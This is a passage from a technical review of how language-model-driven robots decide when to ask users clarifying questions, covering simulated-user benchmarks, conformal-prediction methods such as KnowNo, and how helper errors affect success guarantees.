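Each bracket is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A language model decides in advance which questions are useful by listing every sequence of questions that would identify the target. The rewards for useful questions, r₃, add up to 1 over a task. By default, the help budget is what Ramrakhya and colleagues call K, the smallest number of questions that can identify the target.

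With these rewards, an unneeded question loses the robot only 0.06, including the penalty for the extra step, while finishing the task earns 10. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, the robot gains from an extra question if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. In *Ask4Help*, calling the expert was worthwhile only if it raised that chance by more than about 12 points. Given the 0.6-point threshold, it isn't surprising that the trained robot asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed in homes it had not seen.

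In those homes the robot succeeded in 89.8% of tasks. A version that could not ask questions succeeded in 33.7%, no better than a program that picked one of the candidates at random and then moved it perfectly (37.3%). On harder tasks, where the robot had to tell apart more objects than in training, it succeeded 65.2% of the time with questions and 22.4% without. To do this well, the robot had to be rewarded for useful questions during training. When Ramrakhya and colleagues rewarded only the finished task, it learned nothing, and when they also rewarded physical subgoals, it succeeded in 34.9% of tasks in new homes.

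A GPT-4o baseline, given a few worked examples and a complete, error-free text description of the home, succeeded in 96.2% of tasks in new homes and 94.7% of the harder ones. When it had to explore to fill in the description, its success fell to 61.8% and 49.2%. This suggests that exploring the home was much harder than choosing suitable questions from three templates, although the model asked about twice as many questions as necessary even with the complete description. Ramrakhya and colleagues report no test with people.

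### A language model with preferences

In Ask-to-Act, the user wants a particular object. In *ADAPT*, Patel, Puig and colleagues (2025) studied preferences that a user would not think to mention. For example, a user who asks the robot to "Prepare omelette for breakfast" may also want fresh herbs in it, a side of toast and the meal served on the patio. ADAPT has 8 breakfast tasks and 16 personas. Each persona has about 14 preferences, of which five or six apply to a typical task. Patel and colleagues wrote each preference by hand, along with a small program that checks whether the robot respected it.

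The robot is simulated entirely in text. It types actions such as "Look for eggs" and can ask any question in its own words. A language model plays the user, with instructions that give the persona's preferences, the task and a list of everything in the house. The model answers briefly in the first person. If the robot asks where something is, the model tells it to search.

Patel and colleagues wanted a model that asks about these preferences without any prompting from the user. Their method uses a "teacher", a language model that can read the preferences, and a "student" that can't. At each step the teacher names the action it would take. If the student chose differently, the method has the student suggest a question that might have led it to the teacher's action, such as "What toppings do you want?" when the teacher reached for the almonds. The question goes into the training data only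 if it makes the teacher's action sufficiently more probable for the student:

P(teacher's action | question, history) − P(teacher's action | history) > threshold

Without this step, the student only copied the teacher. It asked about one question per task and satisfied 16.5% of preferences for new personas, while a model that had no training and never asked questions satisfied 28.6%. A teacher that already has the answers has no reason to ask, so a student that copies it learns to act on information it doesn't have.

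| Model | Preferences satisfied, new personas | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained, asks when it chooses | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Trained with the question step | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Untrained, asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher, reads the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

Even the teacher violated a third of the preferences. It would toast the bread and fetch the butter but not butter the toast. If a user explained everything perfectly, this model would still probably not score much above 65.5%. The gain per question also shrank as the model asked more. Compared with never asking, the untrained model gained about 2.5 points per question when it chose when to ask, and 1.0 point when it asked before every action. Many of the extra questions were about things the robot could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

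Patel and colleagues did not penalize questions, and they acknowledge that their trained model asks more than it needs to. They call 22 questions "impractical and overwhelming". By comparison, two people completing a chore together in the TEACh recordings exchanged a little over 13 messages between them on average. Patel and colleagues also cite an analysis by Gella and colleagues (2022), which found that only 1.6% of the messages in TEACh asked for additional information, or about one such question in every five sessions. People may have asked so little because the Commander volunteered what the Follower needed, and because a Commander working from an assigned task has few personal preferences to discover. A scripted user in ADAPT speaks only when the robot asks, so the robot has to ask about things a person might have mentioned unprompted.

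ADAPT's results, like those of Ask-to-Act, come entirely from simulated users.

### Simulated and real users compared

In CoIN, the task from *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024), a person says only "Find the picture", and the robot has to find one particular picture in a house with about five other pictures on average. The robot can ask open questions in its own words. Taioli and colleagues assume that the user knows every detail of the target and answers truthfully.

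The robot tries to question itself before it bothers the user. When it sees a picture, a vision-language model describes it, and a language model then checks the description with questions such as "Is the frame black?" The vision-language model must answer yes, no or "I don't know". Its uncertainty u is the entropy H of the three probabilities, divided by the largest value the entropy can take:

u = H(p) / log 3

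If u is above 0.75, the robot drops that detail from its description. For example, it keeps the detail when the probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 (u = 0.58) and drops it when they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (u = 0.82).

The language model then rates from 0 to 10 how well the cleaned description matches what the user has said so far. The robot stops at the object if the score is 7 or more, moves on if it is below 5, and asks the user a question only if it is in between. On a set of test tasks, self-checking and skipping together raised success from 9.2% to 14.5% and cut the number of questions in successful tasks from 3.6 to 1.7.

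For large experiments, a vision-language model plays the user and answers from a high-resolution image of the target. Taioli and colleagues chose an image over a written description because a description can omit details needed to identify the target. In one of their examples, the target is a picture of a shirtless man. A caption might not mention that he is shirtless, but this detail distinguishes the picture from the others in the house. With this simulated user, the robot succeeded in 6.7% to 14.4% of tasks, depending on the test set. The navigation system it was built on, which can't ask questions, succeeded in at most 0.4%.

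Taioli and colleagues then repeated 40 of the tasks with 20 volunteers, who did two each. Each volunteer looked at a picture of the target and answered the robot's questions in a chat window. The robot succeeded on 17 of the 40 tasks (42.5%) with the volunteers and the same number with the simulated user. This rate is higher than on the full benchmark because the researchers chose tasks in which the robot could detect the target. The volunteers answered slightly more questions per successful task than the simulated user, 1.29 against 1.10. Taioli and colleagues conclude that the simulation is reliable.

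The trial is too small to rule out much besides a dramatic difference. If the two sets of 40 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 22 points in each direction. Both users faced the same tasks, which narrows the interval somewhat. The volunteers were also well suited to the job. They were between 20 and 40 years old, had backgrounds in engineering, computer science or related fields, and could look at the target image throughout, so they knew the same things as the simulated user. The trial therefore tests whether people phrase answers in a way the robot can use, and there was no sign of a problem there. It doesn't cover people who answer from memory or don't much mind which picture the robot finds.

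In a later paper, *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy*, an overlapping group (Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues, 2026) is more critical of the simulated user, pointing out that the model behind it was small and gave answers of limited quality that could differ from run to run. The same model had written CoIN's descriptions of the targets, some of which contained invented details. If a weak model did as well as volunteers with a photograph, success in those 40 tasks may have depended very little on the quality of the answers. The robot asked only about one question per success, and it failed in more than half of the tasks whoever was answering.

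### What the scripts fix in advance

| Benchmark | What is ambiguous | Who answers, and from what | Form of the exchange | People answering the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDN | Where the goal room is | A crowd-worker who sees the planner's next steps | Free text | None; the agent reads recordings |
| TEACh | How to do the chore | A person who knows the task | Free text, no turns | None in the 2021 study |
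| Ask-to-Act | Which of several similar objects | A language model with the simulator's state | Three templates, yes or no | None reported |
| ADAPT | Preferences the user did not state | A language model with a list of preferences | Free text | None reported |
| CoIN | Which of several similar objects | A vision-language model with a picture of the target | Free text | 20 people, 40 tasks |

In all of these benchmarks, the goal exists before the robot says anything. Ask-to-Act stores it as the details of one object, CoIN as an image, and ADAPT as a list of preferences, each with a program that checks it. The robot's questions can only uncover that goal, while in a real kitchen a question may also create one. For example, a person who hasn't thought about how they want their eggs may hear the options and pick one.

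The user also knows the goal completely. Taioli and colleagues let the robot's vision model answer "I don't know" because it would otherwise invent answers, but they assumed the user would never need that option. People can forget which drawer they used or what colour the frame was.

Wording causes fewer misunderstandings in simulation than it might in a house. Ask-to-Act avoids the problem by allowing only yes-or-no answers. CoIN allows free text, but the same vision-language model, LLaVA, described what the robot saw and answered for the user. If LLaVA tends to call a certain shade "beige", it can do so in both roles, while a person might say "cream" and the robot might conclude that it has found a different sofa. The robot did no worse when Taioli and colleagues' volunteers answered in their own words, which is somewhat reassuring, but 40 tasks would not reveal an occasional mismatch of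 this kind.

The scripted user never misunderstands the robot's questions. In Ask-to-Act, the software restricts the model to valid questions, and the answers come from the state of the simulator, so "Is it on the table?" always refers to the intended table. When people answer, the wording of a question can affect how often they are right.

### One request and three people

An example based on the Ask-to-Act request illustrates these assumptions. A woman asks her robot to bring the cup and place it on the coffee table. A green cup is on the kitchen counter and a red cup is on the side table. In the scripted version, she wants the green one. The robot asks "Is it the red cup?", hears "no" and brings the green cup.

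Suppose instead that the person is thirsty and either cup would do. Neither "yes" nor "no" is then a true answer to the robot's question. Whichever she says, the robot will bring a cup she is happy with, as it would have done without asking. The simulator, however, would have counted one of the two cups as a failure.

A robot can't tell from the request whether the person cares, so it needs to know how common indifference is. Let q be the share of requests from people who don't mind which cup they get. A robot that guesses between two cups satisfies all of these people and half of the others, so its chance of success without asking is p = (1 + q)/2. The gain from asking an oracle, 1 − p − λ, is then

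(1 − q)/2 − λ

At λ = 0.2, asking gains 0.3 when everybody has a particular cup in mind, as in the script. The gain falls to 0.1 if two people in five don't mind which cup they get, and to zero if three in five don't mind. A robot trained on the script has learned to ask when it sees two cups, and it would keep asking in a household where most people would be happy with either.

Next, suppose she doesn't know that there are two cups. She wants the green cup, which she left on the counter this morning. Since then, someone has moved it to the side table and put the red cup on the counter. The robot asks "Is it on the kitchen counter?" She says "yes", and the robot brings the red cup. If it had asked "Is it the green cup?", her answer would have been right.

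In Ask-to-Act, asking about location and asking about colour separate the two cups equally well, so both questions earn the same reward. With a real person, the accuracy of an answer about location depends on whether her memory is up to date. If things have moved in one case out of five, her answers about location are right 80% of the time, while her answers about colour might be right nearly always. At p = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, asking about location gains 0.1 and asking about colour gains 0.3. These figures are invented, but asking about colour would still gain more in any home where objects move more often than they change colour. A robot can't learn this from a simulator that answers both questions from the true state of the house.

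In the last case she does want the green cup and says so. While the robot is fetching it, she sees that the red cup is larger and decides that she would rather have that one. The simulator fixed the target at the start, so it would score the red cup as a failure. CoIN's robot has a related difficulty. It adds each answer to a set of known facts about the target, and the rule for updating this set has no step that removes an old fact:

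Fₜ = Fₜ₋₁ ∪ (new answer)

After "green" and then "red", the set contains both, and the language model that scores the match has to guess which one still holds.

The robot could check before putting the cup down by asking, "You still want the green one?", but Ramrakhya and colleagues' efficiency score would penalize the question. They divide a success by 1, plus the difference between the number of relevant questions and K, plus the number of irrelevant or redundant questions. If K is 1, a robot that asks one relevant question and brings the right cup scores 1. If it also asks for confirmation, the second question is redundant and the score drops to 1/2, the same as if it had asked something irrelevant. This penalty makes sense in the simulation, where the user cannot change her mind, but not for a user who can.

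In ADAPT, a language model plays the user. If the persona is flexible, the model is instructed to choose arbitrarily and tell the robot which other options would be fine. The script leaves out users who overlook an object or contradict themselves, because the model has the complete list of objects in the house and must stay consistent with what it said before.

### Why researchers script the ambiguity anyway

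These simplifications are useful because they let researchers measure asking on its own. Ramrakhya and colleagues say they constrained their questions to study the problem in a controlled way and to separate the kinds of error a robot can make. When they compared 89.8% with 33.7%, they knew how often a random choice would succeed because they had placed the ambiguity themselves, so they could attribute the rest of the improvement to the questions. In recordings from real homes, nobody would know how many requests were ambiguous, so a robot that rarely asked might be overconfident or might have had easy requests.

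In CoIN, a robot that asks excellent questions can still fail because it gets lost, and one run in the simulator can take up to five minutes. Zorzi and colleagues therefore built QAsk-Nav, a benchmark that tests the questions without navigation. The robot reads a description of the target and looks at a series of pictures. For each one, it either says whether this is the target or asks a question first. A vision-language model that can see the target answers its questions. One wrong decision ends the episode. The target always comes last, so a robot can't finish an episode by rejecting every picture.

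To make the pictures hard to tell apart, Zorzi and colleagues used an image-editing model to change the object's colour, a distinctive feature or its surroundings. They also wrote descriptions at six levels of detail, from "bed" to "blue patchwork bed near a wooden nightstand", which lets experimenters control how ambiguous a request is. A robot with good judgement should ask more when it hears "bed" than when it hears the full description, and the benchmark can test this. A collection of natural requests would not describe the same object at six levels of detail.

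This defence works well for choosing a question that separates the candidates, but less well for deciding whether to ask at all. Every ambiguity type in Ask-to-Act requires at least one question, so the benchmark contains no requests that a sensible robot would carry out without asking, and it can penalize too many questions only by counting them. QAsk-Nav is better because some pictures plainly do not match the description, and the robot can reject them without help. But the user still wants exactly one bed and can see it.

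Experimenters can control the ambiguity without making these assumptions about the user. ADAPT makes users flexible with one sentence in a prompt. In Ask-to-Act, an indifferent user would need a third answer, "either", and a rule that counts any of the cups as a success. A user with an outdated memory could answer questions about location based on where things were an hour earlier. The experimenter would still know the right outcome in every case, and the robot would have a reason to prefer some questions to others and sometimes to ask none.

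## How does conformal prediction tell a robot when to ask?

A robot that asks when it is unsure needs a cut-off for "unsure". The robot in CoIN and the agent in VNLA use fixed cut-offs. These can work well, but the user can't tell from them how often the robot will fail. With conformal prediction, the user chooses an acceptable failure rate, ε, which determines the cut-off together with a few hundred solved examples.

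Ren and colleagues brought conformal prediction to robots that plan with language models. Their version, KnowNo, controlled the kitchen robot that had to choose between a metal bowl and a plastic one.

### Five options and a letter

KnowNo starts with a text description of the scene. For the kitchen robot, this includes the objects on the counter, the person's request and a few worked examples from other scenes. A language model uses this text to write four possible next steps that differ in meaning, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave. A program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. The model then answers with a single letter. The probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option, written f.

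Scoring letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias against longer options. A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for the pieces, so a long sentence tends to score lower than a short one that means the same. In simulated tasks with vague quantities, where the options varied most in length, Ren and colleagues found that the robot asked for help every time when they scored whole sentences, but in 79% of tasks when they scored letters.

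The fifth option covers cases in which none of the other four is right. Without it, the correct answer would sometimes be missing from the list, and no cut-off could add it.

### Setting the threshold

To calibrate the robot, researchers collect N scenarios of the kind it will meet and label the correct option in each. For scenario i they compute a score that is high when the model had little confidence in the correct option:

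κᵢ = 1 − f(correct option in scenario i)

They sort the scores and pick one of them, q̂:

q̂ = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest score

The half-brackets mean rounding up. When a new request arrives, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q̂, and these options form the prediction set C. If C contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose. The method guarantees the following coverage:

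P(correct option is in C) ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose there are 400 calibration scenarios and ε is 0.15. Then 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so q̂ is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the plastic bowl has a confidence of 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which one to use. If the plastic bowl had 0.71 and the metal bowl 0.22, the robot would use the plastic bowl without asking.

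A more obvious way to build the set is to add options, from the most probable down, until their confidences sum to more than 1 − ε. Ren and colleagues used this rule as a baseline called Simple Set. In the example, the two bowls' confidences sum to 0.83, just short of the 0.85 threshold, so the rule adds a third, irrelevant option and the robot asks about it too. Simple Set also treats the model's confidences as true probabilities, which they may not be.

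Conformal prediction doesn't need that assumption. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 341/401 chance, or 85.04%, of being no higher than the 341st smallest old score. A poor model gives little confidence to correct options, which raises q̂, enlarges the sets and leads to more questions, but coverage stays the same. GPT-3.5, for example, favoured the letters D and E over A and B whatever they stood for. With GPT-3.5, the robot still planned correctly in 87% of kitchen tasks, but it needed help in 86% of them, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

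The 85% is an average over all requests, so it may not hold for a particular kind of request or person. In one scenario, the request was "Put the soda in the drawer" in a kitchen with a top drawer and a middle one. KnowNo kept only the option with the top drawer and didn't ask. It succeeded because the goal happened to be the top drawer, which the language model tends to favour. A person who always used the middle drawer could find the soda in the wrong place every time, while successes on other requests kept the average at 85%.

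### Reusing one calibration set

The 85% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets, so, taken literally, it requires researchers to label 400 new scenarios for every request. If they reuse a single set, the true coverage may be higher or lower than 85%, depending on which scenarios they collected.

Coverage varies between calibration sets, following a beta distribution (a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters N + 1 − v and v. Here N is the number of calibration scenarios, ε̂ is the failure rate used in calibration, and v is (N + 1)ε̂ rounded down. With 400 scenarios and ε̂ = 0.15, coverage averages 85% with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. About one calibration set in a hundred would give coverage below 81%.

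Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate more strictly than the user asked. They lower ε̂ until 99% of possible calibration sets would reach the target. For a target of 85% and 400 scenarios, ε̂ is about 0.11, which selects the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. Average coverage rises to about 89% and the robot asks somewhat more often, but the researchers only have to label examples once.

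### Tasks with several steps

The ranking argument requires independent scenarios, but the steps of one task aren't independent. What the robot sees on the table at step three depends on what it did at steps one and two.

KnowNo deals with this by treating a whole task as one example. In a calibration task, the robot carries out the correct action at every step, and the lowest confidence that the model gave to any of these correct actions becomes the confidence for the task:

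f(task) = min over t of f(correct option at step t)

If the model gave the correct actions 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the task gets the lowest value, 0.4, and its score κ is 0.6. Calibration then proceeds as before, with tasks in place of single scenarios.

During a real task the robot sees only one step at a time, so it can't compute this minimum in advance. Instead, it can apply the threshold 1 − q̂ at each step, because the lowest of several numbers is at least 1 − q̂ exactly when every one of them is. Combined, the sets it builds at each step form the same set it would have built if it had seen the whole task at once. With probability 1 − ε, the correct option is in the set at every step.

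The minimum of ten confidences is usually lower than the minimum of two, so the threshold falls as tasks get longer and the robot asks more often at every step, including the easy ones. Longer tasks also take more time to label, about four hours for 400 examples.

### From coverage to success

So far the guarantee concerns only what is in the set. To turn it into a guarantee about finished tasks, Ren and colleagues consider three cases that can arise at a step:

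1. The set contains only the correct option, and the robot carries it out.
2. The set contains the correct option and others. The robot asks, and the person picks the correct one.
3. The set does not contain the correct option. Either the robot carries out a wrong one, or the person finds nothing suitable and stops the robot.

Conformal prediction limits the probability of the third case to at most ε. The other two cases lead to the correct action, so the task succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε.

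The second case depends on an accurate helper. The calibration data support the claim that the correct option is on the list, but not that the person will pick it. That part of the proof holds "under the assumption of accurate human help" (α = 1 and η = 1 in the notation used here). The more often the second case occurs, the more the guarantee depends on this assumption, and the kitchen robot asked for help in two thirds of its tasks. The next section covers how wrong answers affect the guarantee.

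The person has to pick correctly from a list and, if the right answer is "an option not listed here", supply the missing action.

Tasks with several steps and several acceptable actions require even more from the person. If either the Coke or the Sprite would do, KnowNo's calibration follows the acceptable option in which the model was most confident, and the guarantee applies to that sequence of steps. If the person chooses the other drink, the robot ends up in a situation that calibration did not represent. Ren and colleagues solve this by listing the options in order of the model's confidence and asking the person to choose the highest acceptable one. The ideal helper therefore knows which options are acceptable and sets aside any preference among them.

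Calibration also depends on people, because someone must mark the correct option to compute each κ, and a wrong label would distort the threshold. Ren and colleagues envisage a home robot collecting these examples from its user, who would state their true intentions. The same person would then provide both the labels used to set the threshold and the answers to the robot's questions.

Ren and colleagues also show that the sets have the smallest possible average size if the model's confidences match the true probabilities. But users notice interruptions more than the length of a list. A robot that asks once with four options has a larger average set than one that asks twice with two options each time, yet it bothers the user less. They list fewer interruptions, rather than smaller sets, as a goal for later work.

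### Who answered the robots' questions

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table. A program sampled a goal, such as putting two blocks in the blue bowl, and then made the instruction vaguer, for instance by changing "two" to "a few". Because the program chose the goal first, a correct answer was always available. Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials for each method in each of three settings and set the target at 85%. KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. It asked in 18% of tasks with vague names for objects, 69% with vague positions and 79% with vague quantities.

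On real hardware, an arm sorted toy food onto two plates for a simulated person with fixed preferences for healthy food over things like donuts and Skittles. The prompt revealed the preferences for only ten of the 28 toys, so the robot had to guess or ask about the rest. The kitchen robot handled single requests, from "Bring me a Coke" to disposing of something that "is rotten" when the counter held an apple and a bottle of water. In both settings, Ren and colleagues tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success, so that the methods differed mainly in how much they asked.

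| Robot and method | Correct plan | Finished task | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The sorting robot met its target almost exactly, though with 50 trials the margin of error is about 12 points in either direction. It also interrupted the simulated person in 92% of trials. Its advantage over Simple Set was clearer in single steps, where it asked for help 58% of the time and Simple Set asked 72% of the time. Both robots needed the help because they could only guess preferences missing from the prompt, and asking raised planning success by 35 points.

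The answers the kitchen robot received also referred to goals set in advance. For "Put the Coke in the drawer", the scenario generator picked the top or middle drawer with equal probability and recorded its choice. Ren and colleagues report no test with recruited users who brought their own goals. The experiments therefore test whether the correct option is in the set as often as the method guarantees, but not the second case of the proof.

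### Fewer needless questions

A robot can reach its target success rate and still ask about clear requests or offer odd options. Success rates and help rates don't reveal either problem. If someone asks for a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite and an apple, the robot was right to ask and the correct answer is in the set, but the apple makes the question odd.

Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, therefore counted different kinds of mistake. They tested KnowNo on 200 safety-focused kitchen tasks, using GPT-4 Turbo and a target of 85%. KnowNo asked for help in 51.3% of the tasks with unambiguous instructions, and its prediction set exactly matched the valid options in only 37.5% of tasks.

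They address this by improving the model's confidences before calibration. People mark the valid options in 400 example tasks, and a language model writes an explanation of why those options are valid. For each new request, the robot retrieves the three most similar examples, and the model uses their explanations to reason about the request before scoring the options. The conformal step is the same as in KnowNo.

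| Method | Correct option in set | Tasks with a question | Questions on clear tasks | Set exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 37.5% |
| Retrieved explanations, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 58.0% |
| Retrieved explanations, no calibration | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 93.0% |

In the last row, the model wrote down the valid options after reasoning, without any threshold. It was right more often than with conformal prediction and never asked needlessly. It asked slightly more often overall, but only about ambiguous tasks. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because the uncalibrated version comes with no guarantee. The result is also partly due to the target, since a threshold calibrated to 85% success lets the robot fail in up to 15% of tasks, even when the model could do better. The threshold also relies on single-letter probabilities, which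 capture less of the model's reasoning than a written answer does.

No one answers any questions in this evaluation. Liang and colleagues count a task as a success when the prediction set contains what the user wanted. This definition of success assumes an accurate helper, as KnowNo does, because the user would have to choose the right option, even from a list with an apple among the sodas.

### Teams of robots

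Several robots working together have too many joint actions for a language model to list and score. If each robot can choose from 28 actions, a team of 15 has about 5 × 10²¹ joint actions at every step.

In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024), the robots choose actions in turn. Each robot's language model receives the mission, the team's actions so far and the choices of the robots before it, and scores only that robot's 28 possible actions, so fifteen robots need 420 scores per step. For calibration, Wang and colleagues join all the robots' decisions into one sequence and, like KnowNo, use the lowest confidence in it.

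They tested the planner on 110 household missions in simulation, with teams of up to 15 robots and 30 calibration sequences per mission. With GPT-3.5, the robots planned correctly in 94.59% of missions at a target of 90%, and in 96.57% at a target of 95%. The second result is above its target because the calibration set is small. With 30 sequences and a target of 95%, the formula picks the largest score, which gives an expected coverage of 30/31, or 96.8%.

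The robots asked for help with 4.44% of decisions at the lower target and 8.1% at the higher one. These rates are much lower than the kitchen robot's 67%, but they are per decision. At a rate of 4.44%, the robots would still ask the person four or five questions in a mission with 100 decisions. With the older and weaker Llama 2 model, the rate at the lower target was 25%.

Before asking a person, a robot with more than one option left can also ask its teammates to choose again in a different order. If the model is then sure of a single action for each robot, the robot doesn't need to ask a person. In two of five missions that Wang and colleagues tried, one change of order was enough. They argue that this preserves the guarantee because calibration can include sequences in varying orders. That argument fits an order drawn at random better than one the team keeps because it left no doubts,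 since choosing orders that make the model confident also favors orders that make it overconfident. The main experiments don't test this because the robots weren't allowed to change the order.

As in KnowNo, the human operator picks a correct action from the set, preferring the one with the highest confidence if several are correct, or halts the mission. The proof covers this case by "assuming users who faithfully provide help". That assumption is harder to satisfy in a team, because the operator has to judge what one robot should do next given what fourteen others have just decided.

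### From written options to movements

KnowNo also assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out whatever it plans. At the sorting table, the object detector had trouble telling some dark toys apart, such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so Ren and colleagues did not put these toys in the same scene. In the kitchen, about 14% of the robot's movements failed. Later work calibrates parts of the system closer to the robot's cameras and motors, and *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to vision-and-language navigation.

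*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) replaces the written plans with predictions of what the robot would do. The robot arm's control policy can propose many different movements for the same scene. For each of ten proposals, a learned simulator predicts the camera images that would follow, and a vision-language model describes the result in a sentence, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole". These sentences and "none of the above" become the options.

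After calibration, the robot acts if a single movement remains. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it concludes that it can't do the task and asks a person to take over the controls and show it how.

Ambiguous requests are a hard test for this scheme when all ten proposals are alike. Someone says, "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and every proposed movement goes to the right. A vision-language model asked to pick the best option tends to choose the right-hand hole with great confidence. Yuan and colleagues instead have the model list what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning θ, and then score the options under each one:

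P(option) = sum over θ of P(option given θ) × P(θ given the request)

If the model gives a 0.6 probability that the person is right-handed, then "none of the above" gets up to 0.4, because no movement would suit a left-handed person. This gives the robot a reason to ask. The scoring was calibrated on 80 examples and tested on 40 for each task. It reached the target coverage of 85% with fewer questions than asking the model for its confidence directly or having it reason step by step first.

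In trials with a cup and two bins, steering the robot with an uncalibrated vision-language model raised success by 45% when the instructions were clear but only 15% when they were ambiguous. Calibrated questions added another 15% in the ambiguous cases. If each question counts as one step of human effort, the person was involved in about 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will.

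After the robot asks a question, the vision-language model summarises the person's answer, and the summary replaces the original instruction. A careless answer therefore changes the task, whereas KnowNo's user could only choose from the options offered. The method also assumes a competent operator, because the robot later trains on the operator's takeovers. The guarantee covers the robot's choice between acting, asking and handing over, so a well-timed question counts as correct whatever the person replies.

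A list of options works less well when a single network controls the robot from moment to moment. Vision-language-action models do this by turning camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands, many times in one task. *INSIGHT* (2025) trained a separate model to decide when the robot should request help, based on the network's uncertainty about each small piece of its output. The paper treats conformal prediction as a useful baseline for diagnosis and concludes that these robots need methods designed for long sequences of actions.

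Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, keep the guarantee of a chosen success rate but do not use prediction sets. They train a small network to estimate how far the robot's next movement is from what an expert would do. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the expert takes that step instead.

To set the threshold, researchers run complete tasks with each candidate value and count the failures. A candidate passes only if a robot whose true failure rate exceeded the tolerated rate would be unlikely to fail so few times. For example, if the tolerated rate is 20%, a robot that fails at exactly that rate would fail about 40 times in 200 test runs. If the test allows a 1% chance of wrongly passing each candidate, a candidate passes with 26 or fewer failures. Among the candidates that pass, the robot uses the one with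 the fewest calls to the expert.

On a simulated benchmark, with three models and four sets of tasks, the robots met their targets in 11 of 12 combinations and missed the other by 1.1 points. The targets were modest, though most were at least five points above what the robot achieved alone. For the model examined most closely, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%, with the expert taking 49% of the steps. When the expert took the same share of steps at random, success reached only 65.5%, less than a third of the improvement. In VNLA, random timing had achieved about two thirds of the improvement.

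The expert in these experiments is a separately trained control program, available at every step. The method allows for its mistakes. The theoretical limit on failures that Liu and colleagues derive starts from the expert's own failure rate, and their calibration runs include any mistakes the expert makes. On the longest tasks, the expert took two thirds of the steps, but the robot still completed only 42.7% of the tasks, compared with 34.2% alone. The calibration does assume that the same expert will be used later. If a person took over from the program, the certified threshold would no longer apply, whether that person was better or worse than the program.

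## Does the success guarantee hold when the helper makes mistakes?

KnowNo's guarantee depends on a human who will "faithfully provide help". Ren and colleagues list this among the method's limitations and leave human error to later work. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a language model to plan for robots, cites KnowNo's proof for its own guarantee.

A careless helper doesn't affect coverage, but the robot turns fewer of its lists into finished tasks.

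### How far the bound falls

With a fallible helper, a task can fail because the correct option is missing from the set, which happens with probability at most ε. It can also fail because the robot asks, the correct option is on the list, and no correct answer comes back. Suppose that every wrong or missing answer ruins the task, and that the chance of getting a correct answer, αη, is the same whatever list the robot shows. The robot asks in a share h of tasks, so this second kind of failure affects at most (1 − αη)h of them. Therefore

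success ≥ 1 − ε − (1 − αη)h

With an oracle, αη is 1 and the bound is 1 − ε. For the kitchen robot, ε was 0.15 and h was 0.67. If the helper always answers but is right only 90% of the time, the bound drops by 0.1 × 0.67, from 0.85 to about 0.78. If that helper also answers only 70% of requests, αη is 0.63 and the bound is about 0.60. The bounds of 0.78 and 0.60 are calculations for hypothetical helpers, not measurements.

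The bound is slightly pessimistic because it counts some failures twice. When the robot's list lacks the correct option, ε already includes the failure. If coverage is exactly 85%, at least 52 of the 67 questions in every 100 tasks list the correct option. The success rate with the less available helper is then between 0.60 and 0.66. The kitchen robot chose an acceptable plan in 62% of tasks when it never asked for help, so asking this helper might not improve its success rate.

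A stricter ε can make up for the mistakes of a fairly good helper. With the helper who is always present and right 90% of the time, calibrating for 95% coverage would keep the bound at 0.85 even if the robot asked in every task. A stricter ε can't do the same for the helper with αη = 0.63, because the robot would have to ask in no more than about 40% of tasks to reach 0.85, even if its lists never missed the correct option. It already asked in 67% of tasks with less strict calibration, and stricter calibration generally leads to more questions.

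Helper mistakes reduce success more in tasks with several questions. KnowNo's calibration assumes that the robot has taken the correct action at every earlier step, so the guarantee needs every answer to be right. If the helper is right 90% of the time (η = 0.9), tasks with two requests keep 81% of the successes that depend on help, and tasks with three keep 73%. In a mission with four or five requests, as in the 100-decision example for Wang and colleagues' robots, the same helper would answer every request correctly only 59% to 66% of the time.

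The sorting robot asked for help at 58% of its steps. If sorting three toys takes three steps and errors are independent, the same helper would lower its planning success from 76% to about 64%. This assumes that no mistake can be undone, which is too pessimistic because a toy on the wrong plate can be moved.

### Stopping and acting on a wrong answer

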